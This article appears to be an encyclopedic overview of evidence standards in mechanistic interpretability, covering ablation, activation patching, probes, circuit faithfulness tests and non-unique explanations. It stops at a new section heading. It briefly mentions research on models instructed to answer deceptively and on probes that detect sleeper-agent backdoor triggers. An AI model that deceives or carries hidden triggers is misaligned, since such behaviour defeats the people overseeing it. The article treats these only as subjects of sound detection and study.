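# Standards for Publishing Interpretability Findings: Causal Evidence, Null Results and Peer Review

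## Mechanistic claims and the kinds of causal evidence behind them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Developers design a network's training procedure, but the procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves, so nobody writes down the method a trained model uses to refuse a request or finish a sentence. Researchers try to recover that method. Their typical result is a mechanistic claim, an account of which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and how.

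Interpretability has no agreed standard for the evidence a mechanistic claim needs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of standardised evaluation among the field's persistent problems. Many of the proposed standards borrow from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, and most of the disputes centre on a few terms.

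### Inside a network

A language model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of stacked layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons, which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can measure or alter: a head, a layer, a neuron, or a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many activation values.

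Single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated things, and some representations may span multiple layers, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore speak of features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept such as the colour blue. Definitions of the term vary. Barez and colleagues call a pattern a feature only if it both predicts the concept and has a causal bearing on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, apply the word to any subspace of the activations and leave its meaning to be settled by experiment. How much a paper claims when it reports "a deception feature" therefore depends on which definition it uses.

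Researchers often use two tools to find features. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. For example, researchers might collect activations from film reviews already labelled positive or negative and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model, trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. That hope depends on theory, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are rarely active and lie along straight directions.

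A circuit is a set of components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. In the textbook example, a model given the repeating sequence A B C A B should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head writes information about each item into the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. At the later B, a second head, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to C and copy it. This is a complete mechanistic claim because it specifies the parts and what each one does.

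Sharkey and colleagues divide the work behind a mechanistic claim into three steps: split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Most tests build on one of two experiments.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The researcher runs the model on a set of prompts, then runs it again with the component's activation replaced by zero, by its average over many inputs, or by its value on another input. If the model stops completing repeated sequences when an induction head is ablated, but still completes them when a different head is ablated, then the induction head matters to that behaviour.

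Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. An example from Joshi and colleagues uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher stores the activations from the Colosseum prompt, then runs the Eiffel Tower prompt with the stored activation swapped in at one place in the model. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that place carries information that the answer depends on. Repeating the swap at other places shows where it changes the answer.

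### The causal ladder

The claims that such an experiment can support depend on the kind of question it answers. Joshi and colleagues sort these questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers what occurs together, the middle rung what changes under intervention, and the top rung what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues use refusal, a chat model's tendency to turn down harmful requests, as their running example.

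The weakest kind of evidence is correlational. A researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused or complied, then tests whether the activations at some layer predict the label. If they do, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode some other concept, such as the presence of violent words, that affects both the activations and the decision to refuse. The activations would then predict the label even if the layer played no part in the decision.

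On the middle rung, the researcher changes the activations and measures how often the model refuses. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over prompts it refused and subtracted the average over prompts it answered, which gave them a single direction. Intervening along that direction strongly altered how often the model refused. A result like this supports the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't establish that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. Barez and colleagues add that the same model may contain other, unidentified structures involved in refusal.

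The top rung concerns a single event. Suppose a jailbreak has worked and the model has complied with a harmful request. The question is whether a given change to the model's activations would have produced a refusal on that prompt. Sound evidence that it would have supports a claim about that run, but not about other prompts. Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions from the observed run, make the change, and work out the result while holding those conditions fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs only the second step, and they think interpretability experiments seldom reach this rung.

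A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt and change exactly one number, whereas nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress this advantage of interpretability, whose experiments are in principle perfectly reproducible. A rerun seems to settle counterfactual questions about raw activations, such as whether the output would have differed if one value had replaced another. Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to settle this way. An edit meant to add "refusal" may disturb whatever else the same activations carry, and it also changes how the rest of the network processes what it receives. The effect may come from these other changes rather than from refusal, so the counterfactual claim about refusal remains unproved.

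### Necessity, sufficiency and identification assumptions

A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled or altered. Ablating the component tests necessity, and ablating everything else tests sufficiency. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. A component can easily be sufficient without being necessary, as when two heads can each do the same job alone. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

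Researchers define "necessary" and "sufficient" differently, so a paper can meet one definition but not another. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the average share of performance that the model loses under ablation, which is a middle-rung quantity. Joshi and colleagues put necessity on the top rung, because for them it means that the output would have changed on a specific input. They also use "sufficient" more loosely, for any component whose alteration shifts the output on average.

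Uniqueness, a further property, means that no other component or circuit would explain the behaviour equally well. Authors often assert it just by using a definite article, as in "the refusal circuit". A successful patch cannot establish uniqueness, because the experiment shows that one route works and does not test whether others do.

The same difficulty affects claims about where a computation happens. A computation is localised if a few components perform it and distributed if many do. Large transformers usually have spare capacity and may process the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

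Researchers can infer a mechanism from a measured effect only with premises that the measurement does not supply. These premises are identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment's result to single out the causal claim drawn from it. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which calls on researchers to disclose these assumptions, lists the usual ones by method. Researchers who use patching assume that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant, and that the score reflects the property of interest. Those who use SAEs assume that the learned features match the model's own units rather than being one of many arbitrary ways to divide up the activations. Those who use probe-guided ablation assume that the procedure removes the whole concept. Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not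 identification," meaning that an experiment can run perfectly even when any of these assumptions is false.

### Why reading a property does not show that the model uses it

A probe's success is correlational evidence, and the claim that the model uses the information the probe reads is a causal one that needs stronger support. An accurate probe may be detecting something correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. Or the model may represent the property only as a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

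A toy case in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows that a label can be perfectly decodable from a model without affecting its answer. The model scores two possible answers, 0 and 1, and gives the one with the higher score. Answer 0 always scores zero. Answer 1 scores −2 when the true label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore always answers 0, even though anyone who reads the score for answer 1 can recover the true label without error.

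Trained networks, too, evidently retain information that is of no use for their task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on an ordinary language task with models trained on a control dataset, in which a grammatical property such as verb tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task simple enough that the correct way to solve it was known in advance. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the correct order. Probes estimated each position's nesting depth with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but ablating the directions the probes found did not reduce accuracy. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket back to its partner, cut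 accuracy on widely separated pairs by almost 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. These results largely separate what probes can decode from what the model uses, but further interventions indicated that the decoded directions help to compute where the attention goes. The ablation therefore shows that the model did not need these directions at the place where they were removed, which is weaker than showing that it never used them.

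In a model of practical size, the separation between decodability and causality is one of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter Google model that they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break the probe's direction into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1 per cent for random features. Part of that difference comes from the selection, because the shared features were chosen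 partly for their influence on the answer. When the team chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only features. The probe-only features had a weak causal effect, but it was still well above chance.

Probes are still useful for safety monitoring, which requires detecting a dangerous state but not explaining it. Barez and colleagues cite work on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, in which simple probes distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. For researchers who want to claim that a model represents a property, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which a probe can show. Second, removing that information must harm the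 model's performance, which calls for an ablation. Third, inserting the information where it does not belong must make the model treat an input as having a property it lacks, which calls for a patch. The third test is the most demanding because the researcher must induce a specific error.

### Where findings appear, and what reviewers decide

Interpretability results reach readers by several routes, and only some involve peer review. Archival conferences and journals have papers reviewed and keep the accepted ones in a permanent record. Workshops are smaller meetings, usually attached to a conference. Many are non-archival, so authors can generally submit the same work to a conference later. The bracket study by Sharma and colleagues appeared at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Laboratories also publish on their own sites. The best known is Anthropic's Transformer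 Circuits Thread, where the account of the induction circuit first appeared in 2021. Other work starts on forums. The logit lens, a widely used method that reads a model's intermediate state as if it were the final one, began as a 2020 LessWrong post by a pseudonymous author. Influence and formal review are so weakly related in this field that Barez and colleagues colour the references in their map of it by whether each work was formally published.

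A reviewer has to judge whether a paper's evidence supports its claims and whether the result is new and important enough to publish. For a mechanistic claim, the first judgement is harder. Suppose a paper claims to have found the refusal mechanism of a model, and its experiments show that altering one direction changes the refusal rate on a test set. The reviewer must notice that the claim asserts uniqueness while the evidence is interventional, the middle rung of the causal ladder. This mismatch is easy to miss in a field where, by Joshi and colleagues' count, about half of published claims can be read as stronger than their evidence. The reviewer can then ask for experiments that rule out other mechanisms, or for a more modest claim in the abstract.

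## What intervention experiments show, and how their design changes the result

Intervention experiments usually produce a single number, such as the share of a behaviour that a patch restores or a circuit preserves. That number depends on both the model and the researcher's choices about which activations to replace, what to replace them with and how to average the results.

### What a patching score measures

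Activation patching needs two prompts. The model gives the answer under study on the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt changes one detail, such as a name, so that this answer no longer follows. Researchers compare the two runs using logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next words before converting them to probabilities. The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. It is positive when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and each extra point multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7.

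A common score divides the improvement from the patch by the whole gap between the two runs:

share recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. Suppose the difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. The researcher copies one attention head's clean activation into the corrupted run, and the logit difference rises to 1.8. The patch has recovered 2.8 points of the 4.0-point gap, or 70 per cent. Some researchers report only the numerator, here 2.8. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) define the score this way in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* and warn that switching from logits to probabilities can reverse the ranking of components.

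The 70 per cent recovery shows that, for these prompts and these two answers, the head's clean activation carries enough information to restore most of the model's preference. It does not measure the head's share of the computation. The scores of different components need not add up to 100, so another head might also recover 70 per cent on its own, and this head might only pass on what an earlier component computed. The percentage is also not a rate of correct answers. The model switches to the correct answer once the logit difference rises above zero, which in this example takes a recovery of just over 25 per cent.

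### Restoring a component and corrupting it

Copying a component's clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that component alone is sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse, copying its corrupted activation into a clean run, tests whether its normal contribution is necessary for the answer.

The two experiments can give different results for the same head. When either of two heads can supply the correct name alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one has no effect, while corrupting one destroys the answer. A paper that reports only one of the experiments can therefore miss mechanisms in which heads are redundant or work together.

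The same choice arises for whole circuits, where researchers can intervene on the circuit itself or on everything outside it. Two of the resulting tests concern sufficiency. One restores the circuit's clean activations during a corrupted run, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that this lets the clean signal travel through connections outside the circuit. The other ablates everything outside the circuit during a clean run, which is stricter because it blocks those connections.

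A circuit can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two automated methods to extract circuits of attention heads and whole neuron blocks for six tasks in five models. They then compared accuracy on each task after ablating its own circuit and after ablating those of the other five. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit with one method, and by 5.4 points more with the other. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, but they varied so much between examples of the same task that the neurons shared across examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit.

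### The indirect object identification study

Many arguments about circuit tests return to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the paper in 2023.

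The team generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across more than 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. A simple procedure would produce this behaviour: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The team investigated whether the model does something similar.

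The team worked backwards from the output to find the relevant heads, using a technique they called path patching. It isolates a head's direct effect by changing what that head sends along chosen routes while holding the other attention heads at their original values. Three heads in the late layers strongly raised the logit of the correct name. The team suspected that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and checked this using the heads' weights. The input name appeared among the top five outputs in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. One step further back, the team found four heads that turn the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name, mainly by signalling its position. Heads further back detect the repetition.

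The final circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. (A workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.)

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before, and signal where |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each word to the next position |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route |
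| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

When the team ablated all three name movers at once, backup heads unexpectedly took over the copying, so the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. This is called self-repair, and it can make an important component look dispensable.

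Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit against three criteria. For each, they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's activation with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. The average preserves the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

In the faithfulness test, with every head outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. But the team ablated only attention heads and left every block of neurons (MLP) running. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference dropped to −1.1 and the model could no longer do the task. The 87 per cent is therefore the combined performance of 26 heads and all the MLPs, and the study leaves the MLPs'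 role largely unexplained.

Completeness is meant to catch circuits that perform well but leave out part of the mechanism. If a model has two copies of a mechanism, a circuit with one copy can be perfectly faithful. To expose the omission, the researcher removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M. If F is the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

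|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every possible K. There are far too many sets to try them all, so the team sampled them in three ways. Random sets gave small scores, and so did removing a whole class of heads. But a greedy search, which built up K one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, found sets with scores of up to 3.09. That is also 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, by coincidence, and the two figures are easy to confuse. One measures how well the circuit performs, and the other how badly it can diverge from the model after the same heads are gone from both.

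The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. For each head, the researcher looks for a set K of other parts of the circuit such that removing the head changes the result after K has been removed. For example, with three of the four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 1.01, and removing the fourth lowered it to 0.24. Every head passed, some narrowly. For two of the backup heads, the change was about 1 per cent of the full model's logit difference. The test is also lenient because the researcher may choose a different K for each head. A pass shows that the head matters in some altered version of the circuit, which may never arise in normal use.

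A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why the team wanted more than faithfulness. This naive circuit had 13 heads and left out the backup and negative heads. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Random and class-by-class removals showed that it was less complete, though the greedy search found large gaps in both circuits.

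Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and state in their introduction that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

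### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller and colleagues reran the faithfulness test on this circuit and varied its details. They identified six choices a researcher has to make, including what kind of component to ablate and what to replace it with. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same set of choices. The original 87 per cent came from mean-ablating whole heads, except at the word positions that belong to the circuit. Changing one detail at a time moved the score as follows.

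| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections between heads rather than whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100 per cent |
| Use an activation from another prompt rather than an average | Lower |
| Ignore word positions when deciding what to ablate | Lower |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, rather than dividing one average by another | Higher |
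| Compute the mean activations from more sentences | Higher |

The first change matters most because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections, so the test closest to their hypothesis gives a score over 100 per cent. Such a score means the circuit gives the right answer a larger advantage than the model it is supposed to explain does.

Such scores can arise when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. In Wang and colleagues' figures, for example, removing the two negative name movers from their circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, or 114 per cent of the full model's. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48, on a scale where 1 means a match with the full model, for a circuit that handles one kind of ambiguous sentence. A circuit for another kind,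 in a different model, scored 0.07.

A circuit's score can depend on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, while the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs add up to 5, so dividing the averages gives 100 per cent, even though the circuit does not match the model on either prompt. The circuit recovers 75 per cent on the first prompt and 200 per cent on the second, so averaging the two scores gives 137.5 per cent. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the real circuit. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with the middle half spread over as much as 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. They recommend that researchers report the worst cases as well as the average.

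Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so these differences are not just noise. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program. One connection carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection is not part of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information and makes the model fail, so the connection has to be included. Earlier researchers had graded three automated search methods against the zero-ablation circuit and found them imperfect, although all three methods relied on replacement from other prompts. When graded against the circuit defined by replacement, and with two of them adjusted to work on connections, all three scored perfectly.

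For indirect objects, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include the components that determine that a name should come next, while mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted and studies only how the model picks the name. Some choices do have a right answer, though. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit defined by connections needs to be tested by ablating connections.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

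Researchers who want more precision than patching a whole head or layer allows often patch a single direction in activation space. They replace the activation's value along that direction and leave the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a route the model does not normally use.

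A patch along a direction changes the answer only if the activations along it differ between the two prompts (otherwise the patch replaces a value with itself) and later layers respond to changes along it. Both conditions can hold even if the direction doesn't carry the information from the prompt to the answer, because it may be a blend of two unrelated directions that each satisfy one condition. The value along the first, "disconnected" direction differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model responds to it. The second, "dormant" direction could change the output, but its value stays nearly constant across ordinary prompts. When a researcher patches along the blend, the difference in the disconnected part determines the size of the change. The patch also applies this change to the dormant part, which then alters the answer.

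Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The input therefore reaches the output through the third unit, because the first is disconnected (its weight is 0) and the second is dormant (its value is always 0).

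When the network runs on the input 1, its units hold 1, 0 and 1. The researcher then patches from a run on the input 5 along an equal blend of the first two units. This adds 2 to each of those two units, so the three units now hold 3, 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced the third unit, even though the patch does not change that unit.

The team then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. They chose the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. They looked for a direction there with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. Each patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order and was meant to make the model prefer the wrong name.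 The score is the percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference, so a score above 100 means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| What the researcher patches | Direction in the MLP | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

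Without the disconnected part, the residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect, while the MLP direction lost most of it. Patching the entire MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The team also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect, which suggests that such directions need not reflect anything the layer has learned. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which carries everything that passes between layers at a given position, and checking a direction's role in other ways besides measuring its effect on the output.

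Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main argument is that the test can also reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, they take the direction of the third unit, which carries the signal, remove the part that has no effect on the output, and patch again. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count the real pathway as an illusion.

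This calculation depends on scaling. Removing part of a direction leaves a shorter vector, and Wu and colleagues patch with it without rescaling. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to unit length, and say that this would make the discrepancy larger. In the toy network, rescaling removes the discrepancy. The units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5 again. But the misleading blend also passes the rescaled test, so the toy network cannot settle the dispute. Wu and colleagues are still right that a genuine representation may well have a disconnected part, because activations in real models vary along many directions that later weights do not pass on.

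Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in just 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A logit difference can fall by half without affecting behaviour, for instance when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that circuits often spread a signal over several components and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against the same paper's experiment on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may only make the model output one particular answer.

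When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the indirect object task, patching the residual stream changed about 70 per cent of answers and patching the MLP changed 4 per cent, close to the original results. Both groups therefore agree that the MLP carries little information about the order of the names, but they disagree about whether a patch that still works there is misleading or reveals hidden structure. If the claim is about how the model normally produces its answer, such a patch is misleading unless the researcher also shows that the pathway is active on unpatched prompts.

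### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

A similar problem affects edits that permanently change a model's behaviour. ROME, a method Meng and colleagues published in 2022, makes a small change to the weights of one MLP so that the model states a different fact, such as a new city for the Eiffel Tower. A successful edit does not show that the original fact was stored in that layer. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that these edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to hold the fact, as Makelov and colleagues recount.

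ROME edits could succeed by activating a dormant pathway through a layer, whether or not the fact is stored there. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across a range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the increase in the new answer's probability fell below 0.1 percentage points in every case.

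*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, a blog post published at ICLR in 2025, tests whether editing a model's behaviour shows where that behaviour is located, using a different behaviour, truthfulness. It starts from an earlier method that trains a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts their activations towards the average for true answers to make the model more truthful. The tests used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

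Editing the chosen heads improved the combined score for truthful and informative answers far more than editing 16 random heads did (16 random draws, p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But the same activations had determined both the choice of heads and the edit, so the edit may have suited those heads better. To compare the locations fairly, the experimenters trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Edits trained at the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but edits trained at random heads often worked just as well.

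Intervening on sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so the experimenters repeated the test with one head at a time. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If several unrelated heads can each control truthfulness completely, then controlling it through a particular head does not show that the model represents truthfulness there. The chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still be somewhat connected to what the model knows.

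A trained edit adds something new to the model, so one can object that it shows what a head could be made to do, not what it does. That objection supports the blog post's conclusion, since it applies equally to the edits researchers present as evidence of location. The experiment covers one behaviour in one model and does not rule out that some behaviours are localised. But it does mean that anyone who uses an edit as evidence of location should show that equally strong edits elsewhere do not have the same effect.

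### When ablation changes the conditions in which a circuit runs

During a faithfulness test, the components inside the circuit keep running, but the ablation around them changes their inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They argue that it can give a worse circuit a higher score, because that circuit happens to perform better with the altered inputs.

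To test this, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close its output probabilities were to the intact model's. They measured its behaviour on another 100 prompts, for most tasks by how often it gave the same answer as the intact model. A misranking occurs when the more faithful circuit has the worse behaviour. The experiments covered four tasks in pretrained language models, including indirect object identification, and ten in small models with known mechanisms.

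The researchers first built the circuits themselves by swapping components in and out of known ones, so that a search method could not cause any misrankings. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with ones from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of circuit pairs in the four language-model tasks. The rate depended heavily on the replacement used. On a task that involves comparing years, it was 4.4 per cent with activations from other prompts and 53.4 per cent with zeros.

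Misranking rates were higher for circuits from four automated search methods, the kind of circuits researchers would have to choose between in practice. In the language-model tasks, faithfulness misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, even with activations from other prompts. Pooled over the methods, the rate was 18.0 per cent with activations from other prompts, 27.6 per cent with averages and 41.2 per cent with zeros. Most of these mistakes were small. With activations from other prompts, picking the wrong circuit of a misranked pair lost one to two percentage points of behaviour on average.

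To test whether context distortion was the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both the search prompts and the held-out prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

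This is good evidence that the surroundings can determine which circuit scores higher, but weaker evidence that distortion explains misranking in general. The 100 pairs were not a random sample, since each had to be misranked on both sets of prompts and differ in behaviour by at least half a percentage point, and with 50 attempts a reversal could well occur by chance. Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour while replacing the outside activations with ones from other prompts. The circuit they call better is therefore the one that agrees more often with the intact model under that ablation, and it may not be the one that better describes how the intact model works.

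## When several mechanisms fit the same evidence

A circuit search returns one circuit, and interventions on that circuit do not show whether it is the only circuit for the task.

Different circuits can pass the same tests, as a made-up model with three attention heads shows. The wrong answer always scores 1.5 points, and each head adds one point to the right answer, so the full model answers correctly, by 3 to 1.5. A researcher finds that heads 1 and 2 alone still produce the right answer (2 to 1.5) and that ablating both makes the model fail (1 to 1.5), so the pair is both sufficient and necessary. The pair is also minimal, since either head alone would give the wrong answer. But heads 1 and 3 pass the same tests, and so do heads 2 and 3.

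The three pairs form an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues say that a quantity is identifiable up to such a class if it has the same value for every explanation in the class and different values in other classes. In this example, the researcher can identify how many heads the model needs, but not which two.

Further experiments can narrow the set of mechanisms that fit the evidence. Ablating one head at a time changes no answers, so no particular head is essential. Measuring the winning margin would show that the answer wins by 0.5 points with any one pair of heads and by 1.5 points with the full model. The account that fits all these results is that any two of the three heads are enough to produce the answer, and naming a single pair as the mechanism would leave that out.

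### Counting the explanations of a small network

We can't list every candidate explanation for a large model, so we don't know how many would fit the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough for a near-exhaustive search. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

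The team searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they deleted every possible combination of parts and kept the 85 subnetworks that still gave all the right answers. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, or about 45,500 in total.

Researchers tried to match the intermediate steps of just two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which replace a group's activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

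As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates.

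These figures depend on what the team accepted as an explanation. A circuit had to give the right answers with everything else deleted, and an interpretation had to consist of logic gates. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise the team added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The totals also count the same algorithm on different neurons as two incompatible explanations, so they don't show how many different algorithms fit. But Méloux and colleagues showed that very many explanations can meet the field's own criteria, and that preferring the sparsest did not narrow them to one.

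Their evidence about scale is weaker. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers. They could not search the earlier layers, and the whole network has at least that many valid circuits only if those layers contain one too.

### When any algorithm fits any network

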